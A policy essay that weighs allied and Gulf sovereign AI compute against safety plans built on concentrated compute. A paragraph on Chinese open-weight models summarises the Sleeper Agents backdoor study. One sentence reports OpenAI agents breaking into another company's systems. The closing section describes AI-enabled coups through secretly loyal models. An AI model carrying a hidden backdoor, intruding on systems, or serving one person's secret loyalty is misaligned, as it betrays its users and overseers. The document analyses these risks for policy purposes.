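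Saudi Arabia has kept more of its Chinese connections. Fortune (2025) noted that it had agreements with China on transferring defence technology, and that Aramco spoke openly about using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. American officials can fairly see these ties as a risk, but DeepSeek's models also give Aramco a fallback if an American supplier withdraws.

Even a host with no links to China might misuse the compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the countries hosting the build-out will shape who controls AI and how people use it. They warn that authoritarian governments could use AI for repression and are more likely to hide accidents. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are monarchies that jail critics, and the man who controls G42 also oversees the UAE's security policy. A data centre that serves an American model holds a copy of its parameters, which the host's intelligence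 service might try to steal. Encryption and guards make theft harder, but the host controls the land, the power supply and the police.

The US administration replies that selling the chips will "promote continued American AI dominance" and that its conditions manage the danger. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls the approach "Compute Diplomacy". The administration's supporters add that the Gulf would otherwise buy from China, but Huawei makes too few chips to have filled a campus of this size, which weakens the argument. Still, the United States gained something valuable, because the UAE chose American technology over Chinese when it might have gone on using both.

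The Gulf companies stress trust and mutual investment. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, pointed to Emirati investment in American data centres, energy and chip factories (*Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, 2025). This investment is a better answer to the charge of disloyalty than to the charge of authoritarian rule, which it cannot change.

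### Does hosting give leverage?

A host might still gain power over its tenants. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described what became known as the "obsolescing bargain". A foreign company can demand good terms before it invests, but afterwards it cannot move the mine or oil well, so the host government can raise taxes or demand a share. Saudi Arabia demanded a share of Aramco from its American owners, buying 25% in 1973, 60% by 1974 and all of it by 1980.

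The UAE could put similar pressure on OpenAI by delaying a power connection, raising the price of electricity or refusing permission to expand. If OpenAI had a gigawatt of compute in Abu Dhabi and could not quickly get as much power elsewhere, it would have a strong reason to lobby Washington against any order that might upset the UAE.

However, a host country would gain much less from seizing an AI data centre than an oil field. Saudi oil was still valuable decades after 1980, but a cluster falls far behind new chips within three years. Only American companies can supply enough replacements. OpenAI could also stop updating its models and move customers to other sites. The host's bargaining power would peak soon after the chips were installed, then decline unless replacements kept arriving.

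The June order is the only real test so far of whether hosting data centres protects a country's access to American models. It did not help, as countries whose Amazon data centres had been serving Fable 5 lost it along with everyone else. But the order was easy for Washington, because Stargate UAE had not opened and Anthropic was not going to be its tenant. A similar order against OpenAI in 2028 would put far more American money at risk.

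Investment gives the Gulf states another kind of influence. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, was one of the first investors in Stargate, and Lee reports that funds in the region have discussed joining an OpenAI financing round of $20–30 billion. Humain plans a venture fund of at least $10 billion that will invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centres or employ people in the kingdom. A large stake can give an investor access to a company's executives, but American companies must still obey the Commerce Department.

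The strongest case for calling the Gulf projects a hedge depends on who owns the chips. If G42 owns those in Stargate UAE, as Epoch AI thinks likely, it could keep them running after an American cut-off and load other models, such as the UAE's own open-weight Falcon series, from a state research institute in Abu Dhabi. G42 would need enough staff of its own to run the site. It would also be breaking its agreement with the United States, whose forces help protect the UAE from Iran, so it would do this only in an extreme crisis. But the UAE would have about 2 million H100-equivalents to fall back on, far more than any European government.

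Selling a majority of G42 to American owners would probably get the UAE more chips. But those owners would have to obey US government orders, including an order to shut the machines down, so the UAE would lose the main reason to call the chips a fallback.

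## How much could allied compute do on its own?

A large EU gigafactory could run an existing AI model for millions of public employees, but it could not train one to match the best American models of 2028. Running a model matters more than training one to a government worried about being cut off, because a ministry that lost its American supplier would need a replacement that week.

### A training run on 100,000 chips

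To estimate how much training a cluster can do, multiply the number of chips by their speed, by the share of that speed they actually reach, and by time. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from one another, so 40% of full speed is a good result. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, the minimum for a large gigafactory after expansion, would therefore perform:

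100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

A training run of that size would have been at the frontier in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's best model in May 2025, took about half as much compute. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Estimates for 2026 are rougher. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong post, estimated that training Anthropic's Mythos took about 10^27 operations, reasoning that a leading company could use 200,000 H100s, or a similar number of other chips, for one three-month run. The estimate assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but about twice as fast. Also using 8-bit arithmetic, 100,000 chips would perform 6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days and 10^27 in about five months. An ally that had such a cluster today, along with the necessary researchers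 and data, could attempt a model on the scale of Mythos.

By 2028, the 100,000-chip cluster would be far too slow to train a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs would grow from 10^27 operations in early 2026 to 2.5 × 10^28 in early 2028. Growth may well slow, because chip sales are growing only half as fast. Computing power at the largest single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. If training runs grew at that rate, they would reach about 10^28 operations by early 2028. Even using 8-bit arithmetic, the cluster would need between four and ten years to complete a run in that range, and its chips would be obsolete long before it finished.

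Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reached a similar answer in November 2025. It projected that the largest training run in two years' time could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, 25 times as many as the cluster in the example.

The gigafactories may not have even 100,000 chips by then, since a large site could open with 40,000 as late as the end of 2028. The calculation also covers only the final training run. Developers need a lot more compute for the experiments and failed attempts that come first.

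Training methods keep improving, so a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations in 2029 should be much better than one trained with the same amount in 2025. But other developers will have the same methods. Epoch AI expects more than 200 models trained with over 10^26 operations by 2030, so a gigafactory's model would be one of many at that scale.

### Seven gigafactories against one site in Memphis

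The seven planned gigafactories would together have at least 600,000 H100-equivalents after expansion. (The total would be 525,000 if each site had only 75,000, and 700,000 if each had 100,000.) According to Epoch AI, each of the five largest American sites already has more than all seven would have combined.

| Site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI) | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 1,019,000 |
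| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 818,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 769,000 |
| All seven EU gigafactories, minimum after expansion | 600,000 |

These figures are estimates, based partly on satellite images of cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* says that about 80% of its power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An error that large could put the gigafactories ahead of Microsoft's Atlanta site, but not ahead of Colossus 2. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, six times the gigafactories' combined minimum. Probably none of the gigafactories will have opened by then.

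The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The seven gigafactories would have made up 4% of that. If global capacity keeps growing at its recent pace, their share will be well under 1% when they are complete.

The difference in spending explains most of this. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, it would spend more in a year than the roughly €30 billion that the EU expects public and private investors to put into all seven gigafactories.

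Private companies are also building faster in Europe itself. Epoch AI expects a data centre at Sines in Portugal to reach 470,000 H100-equivalents by September 2027, over a year before the gigafactories are likely to open. That would be more compute than four gigafactories of the minimum size. But Nscale, a British company, owns the chips and Microsoft will use them, so Portuguese ministries would have no particular claim on that compute.

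A gigafactory without American chips would probably look like Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost $6.4 billion. A Meta site in Aiken, South Carolina, has 147,000 for $4.9 billion, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. Huawei therefore paid more than twice as much per unit of computing power. Europe has no chipmaker comparable to Huawei, so replacing Nvidia would presumably cost it even more.

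### Running a model for a population

A cluster that was big enough to train a competitive frontier model last year is too small this year. Serving a model to the public takes a more definite amount of compute, which depends on how many people use the model and how heavily they use it. Seven separate gigafactories could also share that work.

OpenAI is the best yardstick. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts its total capacity at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, including everything it used for research and training. OpenAI said in October 2025 that about 800 million people used ChatGPT each week. If half its capacity served users, it needed about one H100-equivalent for every thousand of them. At that rate, serving all 450 million people in the EU would take about 480,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than the seven gigafactories should have.

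If America cut off access, allies would need a narrower service. If ten million doctors, police officers, tax officials and other public employees each used a model ten times as heavily as the average ChatGPT user, they would need about 100,000 H100-equivalents, or one large gigafactory. This estimate is rough, and its weakest assumption is how heavily people would use the model. Engineers running AI agents to repair software all day could need far more than ten times the average.

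H100-equivalent figures probably understate how much new chips will help. The unit compares how fast chips calculate, but inference often depends on how fast they can read memory and exchange data. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A gigafactory that opened with the latest chips could therefore serve more people than the same H100-equivalent capacity did in 2025.

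A single ministry could start much smaller, by running an open-weight model on a few servers. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is one of the largest such models, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to Tunguz (2026). Stored at four bits per parameter, it takes up 1.4 terabytes. A server with eight H100 GPUs has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, so three servers could hold a copy, with some room left for users' conversations.

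interface, a European think tank, questioned in a policy brief whether the gigafactory plan was feasible and objected to how much weight it put on expanding compute. The objection is strong if the aim is to train frontier models. Europe would need more than chips to do that, and the chips it has planned are too few anyway. It is weaker if the aim is to keep hospitals and tax offices running.

### Which model would an ally run?

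Mistral, Europe's main home-grown option, trained its Large 3 model on about 3,000 Nvidia H200s and released it with open weights in December 2025. A large gigafactory would give it more than 30 times as much computing power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that Mistral invested billions in data centres in France and Sweden in early 2026 without waiting for a gigafactory. But in August no European model scored higher than Motif's model, which the South Korean government had just dropped from its contest.

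The stronger open-weight models are Chinese and American. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis to measure how far open-weight models were behind the best publicly available closed models. On December 3, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six.

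Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its general capabilities index, but its *Data Insights* puts the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, found four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so private benchmarks probably better predict how a model would handle unfamiliar work. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the historical range at 6 to 18 months.

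Any of these gaps would be tolerable for most public services. A ministry that switched to a model three months behind would have one about as good as its American supplier was selling in early September, when tax offices could do their work. Security teams would have more reason to worry, because attackers might have the newer model.

Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the gap between open and closed models could also widen where closed labs can learn directly from their users' feedback, which developers of downloadable models mostly don't see. It also predicts that open models will win more of the market for repetitive tasks. That is fairly good news for governments, since much of what they would need in an emergency is sorting forms and answering the same questions repeatedly.

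The strongest fallback model for an American ally is therefore still Chinese, and a government might wonder what it had learned to do. Hubinger and colleagues trained models that wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when told it was 2024 (*Sleeper Agents*, 2024). Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. Nobody has shown that a Chinese developer has released a model trained this way, but testers might miss one.

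Ergo looks like the better choice for most ministries. It is three months further behind on Raschka's measure, but it avoids most of the political difficulty of relying on China. Washington could stop Amazon from releasing a successor, but it could not delete copies allies had already downloaded. A security agency that needed the strongest available model could run a Chinese one on isolated machines and have people check its code.

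An ally with its own cluster could take whichever model it chose and keep training it on new data in its own language. This takes far less compute than training a model from scratch, and the model would become outdated more slowly if new releases stopped.

### What delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to find out why companies put AI data centres in some countries rather than others. They used it to estimate the value of a hypothetical 100-megawatt site of Nvidia GB200 chips in each of ten countries. Such a site would hold the equivalent of just over 100,000 H100s, about as many as a large gigafactory.

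The main assumptions are that the owner initially earns $10 an hour per chip, keeps the chips busy 70% of the time, replaces them every four years and runs the site for 12 years. The model discounts future income at 6% a year, after inflation. It averages two cases, one where the owner waits for a grid connection and one where the owner burns gas on site until the connection arrives.

An American site comes out at about $10 billion over its life. The researchers then changed one thing at a time:

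| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| Opening one year late | $543 million |
| Doubling the price of electricity | $441 million |
| Losing typical state tax breaks | $338 million |
| A 20% tariff on servers, partly passed on to buyers | $172 million |

Their main conclusion is that "time to power", the wait before a site can switch on its chips, matters more than anything else on the list, because chips make up most of the bill and cost about the same everywhere. Cheap land or labour therefore makes little difference.

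The United Arab Emirates ranks first, at about 22 months from project approval to first operation, and the United States second, at 24. Finland, Canada and India come next. Britain takes about 34 months, South Korea 40 and Germany, in last place, 42. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth. A long war with Iran would push the UAE down to sixth.

The timelines are less certain than the ranking suggests. The researchers have only moderate-to-low confidence in those outside the United States, and the Emirati figure relies heavily on projections for Stargate UAE. But even a large error would leave Germany with a problem, because the EU's 18-month deadline for opening a gigafactory is less than half the typical German wait. A bidder there would need a site with power already available or would have to start well before signing.

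Most of the $543 million comes from discounting. At 6% a year, $10 billion that arrives a year late is worth about $570 million less today. For an investor, a year's delay is a tolerable cost of about 5%. A government buying a fallback would also have no fallback during that year.

Customers matter even more than speed. In the model, 5% more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5%, which is more than a year's delay takes away. The researchers conclude that governments should speed up permits and grid connections rather than offer subsidies, because a data centre that can get online will make a good profit without them. But they assume that revenue is the same in every country. Deutsche Telekom's complaint about the gigafactories was that it might not find enough customers, a problem that faster permits wouldn't solve.

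### When the insurance is worth buying

Suppose a full cut-off from American AI would cost the EU €200 billion, a little over 1% of its yearly economic output. Suppose too that domestic compute would prevent 30% of that loss, or €60 billion, and would cost €6 billion a year. That is about what the gigafactory programme would cost if investors spread its €30 billion over five years. The break-even chance of a cut-off is:

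(yearly cost − yearly revenue) ÷ loss avoided

With no revenue, that gives 6 ÷ 60, or 10% a year. As pure insurance, the programme is worth its cost only if Europe should expect a cut-off at least once a decade. The June order does not show that the risk is that high, because a €200 billion loss would require a much longer cut-off, probably one that included cloud services as well as models. Governments might reasonably pay somewhat more than the break-even price, as homeowners do for fire insurance, but probably not several times more.

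The programme's net cost depends heavily on revenue. At Carnegie's opening prices, 600,000 H100-equivalents would earn about €11 billion a year, and the programme would make a profit at first. But prices fall as chips age, and European sites might struggle to fill their space, so a third of that revenue may be a safer guess. With €4 billion of revenue, the net cost would be €2 billion a year and the break-even chance would drop to 3.3%.

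| Case | Yearly cost | Yearly revenue | Loss avoided | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity kept idle for emergencies | €6 billion | None | €60 billion | 10% |
| Capacity sold, but the state can take it back | €6 billion | €4 billion | €60 billion | 3.3% |
| Half the capacity sold on leases the state can't break | €6 billion | €3 billion | €30 billion | 10% |
| One large site for essential services | €1 billion | None | €30 billion | 3.3% |

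The worry is that a consortium that rented half its chips to Microsoft might be unable to break the leases. The rent would cover half the cost, but governments would have only half the chips in a crisis. If that halved the loss avoided, the insurance would be no better value than before. The revenue helps only if the leases let governments reclaim the chips, and tenants would want a discount for accepting that.

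The single site is good value because it would serve the most important uses first. It would cost about €1 billion a year and, by the earlier estimate, could serve ten million public employees. If it prevented half of the €60 billion loss, it would break even at a yearly risk of 3.3%, even with no paying customers. The other €5 billion a year would then prevent only the remaining €30 billion, so without customers it would need a yearly risk of nearly 17% to break even.

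## Does allied hedging weaken safety plans built on concentrated compute?

Allied hedging has so far done little to weaken safety plans built on concentrated compute, because the European, Japanese and Korean programmes are too small to train frontier models. The Gulf campuses matter more, even though Washington and American companies have more say over them than over most other allied projects. A slowdown would require the allies' consent only if it lasted for years.

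### Why concentrate compute?

Governments can control chips more easily than data, algorithms or finished models, which are easy to copy and therefore hard to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons: big clusters are hard to hide, governments can deny people access to chips, anyone can count chips and measure their speed, and only a few companies can make them. A regulator could therefore use compute to find out who is building powerful AI, influence who gets to build it, and enforce the rules.

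The paper doesn't argue for keeping all the chips in America, and its 19 authors disagree about which controls would be wise. It discusses subsidising compute for poorer countries and warns that controls could put too much power in too few hands. But it also notes that if many states had a lot of compute, coordinating its responsible use could be harder.

A few months later, one of the 19 turned the idea into a plan for an international agreement, *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024). Member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stop non-members from undercutting them. A state that broke the rules could lose access to frontier chips and models. The United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe would form the core, because together they contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

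Some later proposals are stricter. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would bar a state from importing advanced chips unless an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require monitoring of every group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. The treaty would start with the United States and China and later add other countries.

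Some people in Washington also support concentrating compute. Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a "control" strategy, whose backers think the harm from letting transformative AI spread beyond a handful of close allies would outweigh the benefits of extra exports. The AI Diffusion Rule came close to this strategy. It covered the storage of advanced models' weights as well as the sale of chips, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025).

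Most of these plans could include close allies. A German cluster would fit into O'Keefe's scheme as long as Germany enforced the common rules. It would be a problem mainly for a plan in which Washington alone decided who could train which models.

Concentrating compute is supposed to make AI safer because it leaves fewer sites to monitor, fewer competitors, fewer places from which to steal a model, and fewer governments that have to agree to a pause. It is also supposed to give the leader time to be careful.

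### Fewer sites to monitor

Relatively few data centres host much of the world's frontier compute, so Sastry and colleagues think regulators could keep track of it. The allied programmes would add perhaps two dozen large sites. Most would be easy to find, since governments are paying for them and announcing their locations.

Small fallbacks would be harder to track. A ministry that ran the Chinese model Kimi K3 on three servers would have 24 H100s, enough to come under the draft treaty's monitoring. If thousands of ministries, hospitals and banks did the same, inspectors would have far more places to visit than if those users shared seven gigafactories. But none of those sites could train a frontier model, so inspectors could ignore them under a regime that covered only training.

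Monitoring also requires a regulator with legal powers, and Europe is ahead of the United States there. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A 90-day run on 100,000 H100-equivalents would take about thirty times that many. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Europe had already made much of the law that Amodei wants in America. But the AI Act exempts models used solely for defence or national security, and a government might use a sovereign cluster for those purposes.

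Inspectors cannot tell from a chip count whether the owner is training a new model or running an existing one. Sastry and colleagues discuss physical limits on the connections between chips, which could let a site serve many users but stop it from combining all its chips in one large training run. Such limits would suit a government that wanted only a fallback, but the EU also intends its gigafactories to train large models.

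### A lead that can be spent on caution

A developer that is a year ahead of its rivals can pause for a month to test a model and keep its lead, but one that is three weeks ahead would lose it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues apply this reasoning to countries, arguing that democracies face more pressure to cut corners on safety in a tighter race and less when they have a clear lead. They want democracies as a group to hold that lead, so building a cluster in Finland instead of Texas would not shrink it.

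Even if only the American lead mattered, the gigafactories would barely reduce it. The United States has roughly 11 million of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents. If American companies got the 600,000 planned for the gigafactories, the American stock would grow by less than 6%. The compute used for frontier training grows about fivefold a year, and at that pace a 6% increase takes about two weeks. The American stock will be several times larger by the time the gigafactories open, so the same 600,000 will then equal only a few days of growth.

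The same number of chips would matter far more in China, where it would equal nearly a third of the current stock. So an ally that let its chips reach China would damage the American lead much more than one that kept them for its own hospitals. Supporters of concentrated compute have good reason to care about allies' customs enforcement, but that is a separate question from whether allies should own chips.

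It is also uncertain how much caution America's lead over China could allow. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development, and that the lead is nowhere near that long (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). If he is right, concentrating compute in America would not provide enough time, even if every ally gave up its programme.

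### Fewer racers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to develop the first powerful AI, and is the clearest source for the claim that more competitors make such a race more dangerous.

In the model, each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

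A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger *μ* is, the more skill matters compared with recklessness. When *μ* is small, even a weak team can get ahead by dropping its precautions.

The researchers looked for the equilibrium, the point at which no team could do better by changing its safety level alone. They did this for three situations: teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *e* is 0.5:

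| What teams know | Two teams, *μ* = 1 | Five teams, *μ* = 1 | Two teams, *μ* = 5 | Five teams, *μ* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. Then only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. At this level of enmity, five teams become safer than two once *μ* passes about 3.8.

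Real AI developers are closer to knowing everybody's capability, because they publish test results and analysts photograph their data centres from space. What matters then is the leader's margin over the runner-up. Suppose the leader is ahead in capability by *Δ* and chooses safety level *s*. The runner-up can win only by lowering its own safety to just under *s* − *Δ*, so winning would be worth about *s* − *Δ* to it. Letting the leader win would be worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up will hold back as long as:

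*s* − *Δ* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*

The leader can therefore set its safety level as high as *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* at 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, it would choose 0.4, and the chance of disaster would be 60%. A lead of 0.4 would cut that chance to 20%.

This formula does not include the third-placed team. The number of teams matters in the model only because each newcomer's capability is drawn from the same range as everyone else's, so a newcomer might turn out to be first or second. Nobody expects a gigafactory that opens in 2028 with 40,000 H100-equivalents to rank that high. If everyone knows it is far behind, then in this model it does not affect how careful the leader can be.

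The two front-runners may well both be American. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another, and moving every allied chip to the United States would not widen the gap between them. Armstrong and colleagues suggest persuading teams to merge, or building trust between them to lower *e*. By that logic, an agreement between two Californian companies would do more for safety than cancelling all seven gigafactories.

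Stargate UAE should give OpenAI about 2 million H100-equivalents by early 2028, which could put it further ahead in the AI race or help it catch up. But hosting the project would not make the UAE a competitor in that race.

The model leaves out the danger from slower teams because it stops when the first team finishes, so only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality, a European or Korean developer might build an AI system in 2030 that matches the best American one from 2028 and could, for example, help someone attack a power grid. Each additional developer at that level adds another chance of an accident or a careless release. The danger would be smaller if the leaders had found good safeguards by then and shared them.

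### Fewer places to steal a model from

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without its developer's safeguards. Keeping fewer copies in fewer buildings should mean fewer chances to steal them, and a thief needs to succeed only once. If each of five American sites had a 2% chance a year of having a secret model stolen, the combined chance would be just under 10%. A sixth site with the same security would raise it to about 11%, but a sixth site with a 10% chance would raise it to almost 19%.

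Most of the allies' public compute would not add to the risk of model weights being stolen. A ministry that runs an open-weight model is using weights that anyone can already download. Mistral or a Korean developer might keep some models' weights secret, but a spy service that could steal OpenAI's best models would have less use for theirs.

The risk of theft rises when an American company puts its own closed models in a foreign data centre. This is the main safety objection to the Gulf sites, and it also applies to hyperscalers that rent space in a gigafactory. Amazon already sells access to Claude from data centres in many countries, so commercial demand has spread frontier models well beyond the United States without help from sovereignty programmes. O'Keefe's plan would set security standards for everyone who holds a frontier model, which would reduce the risk more directly than limiting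 how many chips Germany may buy.

Concentration also creates a security risk. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm a rival. Iran has already attacked Amazon's sites in the Gulf. A few enormous sites are easier to guard than many small ones, but losing one does more damage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues see this as a reason to spread compute across allied territory.

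### Would a slowdown just move the work abroad?

Several proposals to slow AI development, published in the second half of 2026, are the best test of whether allied compute would hinder such plans. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for a slower pace because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. It proposed outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

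*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines an American law that would, among other things, impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger new model to improve its future models. The law would also let the government block dangerous training or releases. Amodei opposes a full pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first.

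Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers would keep working with the best model they were already allowed to use. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they support each other less than they seem to.

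Even if an American slowdown gave Amodei his extra year or two, European and Korean programmes would still be far behind. A large gigafactory would take years to complete a single 2028 frontier training run.

At full size, Stargate UAE would have about four-fifths of the compute that Epoch AI expected the largest training run of late 2027 to use. If Congress restricted training only on American soil, OpenAI could move its biggest runs to the UAE. But Congress could apply the law to American companies wherever they operate, as the June order did with Anthropic. The UAE would then need another developer able to use the site, but its agreement with Washington reserves the campus for American hyperscalers and other approved companies.

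The effects of a slowdown lasting many years, like the one Lifland wants, would be harder to contain. American companies that trained less would probably buy fewer chips, and Nvidia would look for other customers. An ally that was far behind in 2028 could buy enough chips to reach the old frontier by 2033, and some American researchers might move there. Sastry and colleagues describe two ways to prevent this. A government could cap the number of AI chips that factories produce each year, or a "compute reserve" could buy most of the best chips and control how quickly they reached the market. Either measure would affect both allies and Americans, because nearly everyone's chips come from the same few factories. A cap would also make chips more expensive and discourage investment in new factories, and neither measure would affect the chips that allies already had.

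Washington would therefore need the allies' cooperation for a long slowdown, and some of them would probably give it. The EU already regulates frontier models, and a country without a frontier developer gives up little by limiting frontier training. Almost all allied programmes use American-designed chips, so a rule that only members may import chips would still put strong pressure on them. Buying a fallback model does not weaken that pressure. A European or Korean rival to Nvidia could eventually weaken it, though American export law still reaches the chipmakers that South Korea and Japan are backing.

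The terms would probably be the hardest part of a coordinated slowdown. Amodei says it could be done without sacrificing America's lead. That will reassure Washington, but France would have to accept second place indefinitely under rules the United States helped to write. O'Keefe saw this problem in 2024 and suggested rewarding members for their restraint, for example with access to frontier models or computing capacity reserved for running them. Under his plan, an ally's inference cluster could be part of the reward for joining. He also warned that a member might leave the agreement and keep the chips.

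Some supporters of a slowdown don't want concentration at all. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario Lifland co-wrote, the world delays superintelligence until 2040 while dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the frontier. This would require far more monitoring than Amodei's plan, since many more developers could break the deal. But the allies would have a much better reason to sign it.

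### Does cutting allies off scatter compute?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that Washington would undermine its own aims by neglecting its allies. Middle powers might make their own arrangements with Beijing or form blocs with each other. France and the UAE are already planning a joint AI data centre project worth more than $30 billion. Sastry and colleagues also list "decoupling" among the risks of controlling compute, because countries that fear controls have a reason to build supply chains that the controls don't cover.

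South Korea's response to the June order partly supports this argument. It planned its own cybersecurity and frontier models, so an order meant to limit a dangerous capability to a few actors gave an ally a reason to develop it. But South Korea still lacked enough chips to build a rival to OpenAI.

The argument is stronger for models than for chips, because allies can replace American models much sooner. If a ministry switches to a Chinese model, Washington also loses any say over the safeguards. Chips take longer to replace, so refusing to sell them would reduce the amount of compute in allied hands for some years, although it would also encourage allies to develop substitutes. Cutting off models does not bring even a temporary gain.

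CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, proposed a gentler way to keep compute concentrated, in which the United States would help other countries get useful AI applications so that they felt less need for frontier compute of their own. That was sensible advice in July 2025, but since the June order, allies would want firmer guarantees before relying on such help. O'Keefe's plan included procedures to "check the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states", and allies would now value a promise of that kind more than a discount on an American product.

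People who favour selling chips to allies can also argue that control over compute stays concentrated after the sale. If Washington licenses exported chips and knows where they are, it can refuse further shipments to a customer that misuses them. Congress seems close to requiring the tracking of exported chips. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and a third chip bill, and believes that America can restrain China and still take reasonable precautions.

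That reply is right about visibility but overstates control. A location check can show that 100,000 chips are still in Catalonia, but not whether they are being used to answer tax questions or to train a model that can hack banks. If Spain refused to let anyone look, Washington could stop selling it chips, but the ones already installed would keep running. Washington would need the help of European inspectors to find out what they were being used for.

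## Could allied compute restrain the United States?

Allied compute could help an ally refuse American demands, but could do little to stop an American government from misusing AI at home. Independent testing is currently the most far-reaching outside check on American AI, and it needs few chips but depends on American cooperation.

The argument for outside checks is that concentrating compute makes safety depend on one state, or on a small group that one state leads. A long lead gives that state time to be careful, but its government might not use it that way. If Washington abandoned safety precautions or used the best models against its political opponents, countries without their own compute capacity could do little more than object.

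### How AI could help someone seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by the research group Forethought, describes the worst version of this danger. Anyone seizing power has so far needed many people to go along with it, including soldiers, police officers and civil servants, and some of them refuse. On December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers held back, which obedient machines would not have done, and enough lawmakers got inside to vote the decree down. Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

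A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obeyed only him. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve one person, and that loyalty might pass to later models and into the army. Or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design and political strategy. This last route matters most for compute policy, because it gets easier when one project is far ahead and few outsiders know what its models can do.

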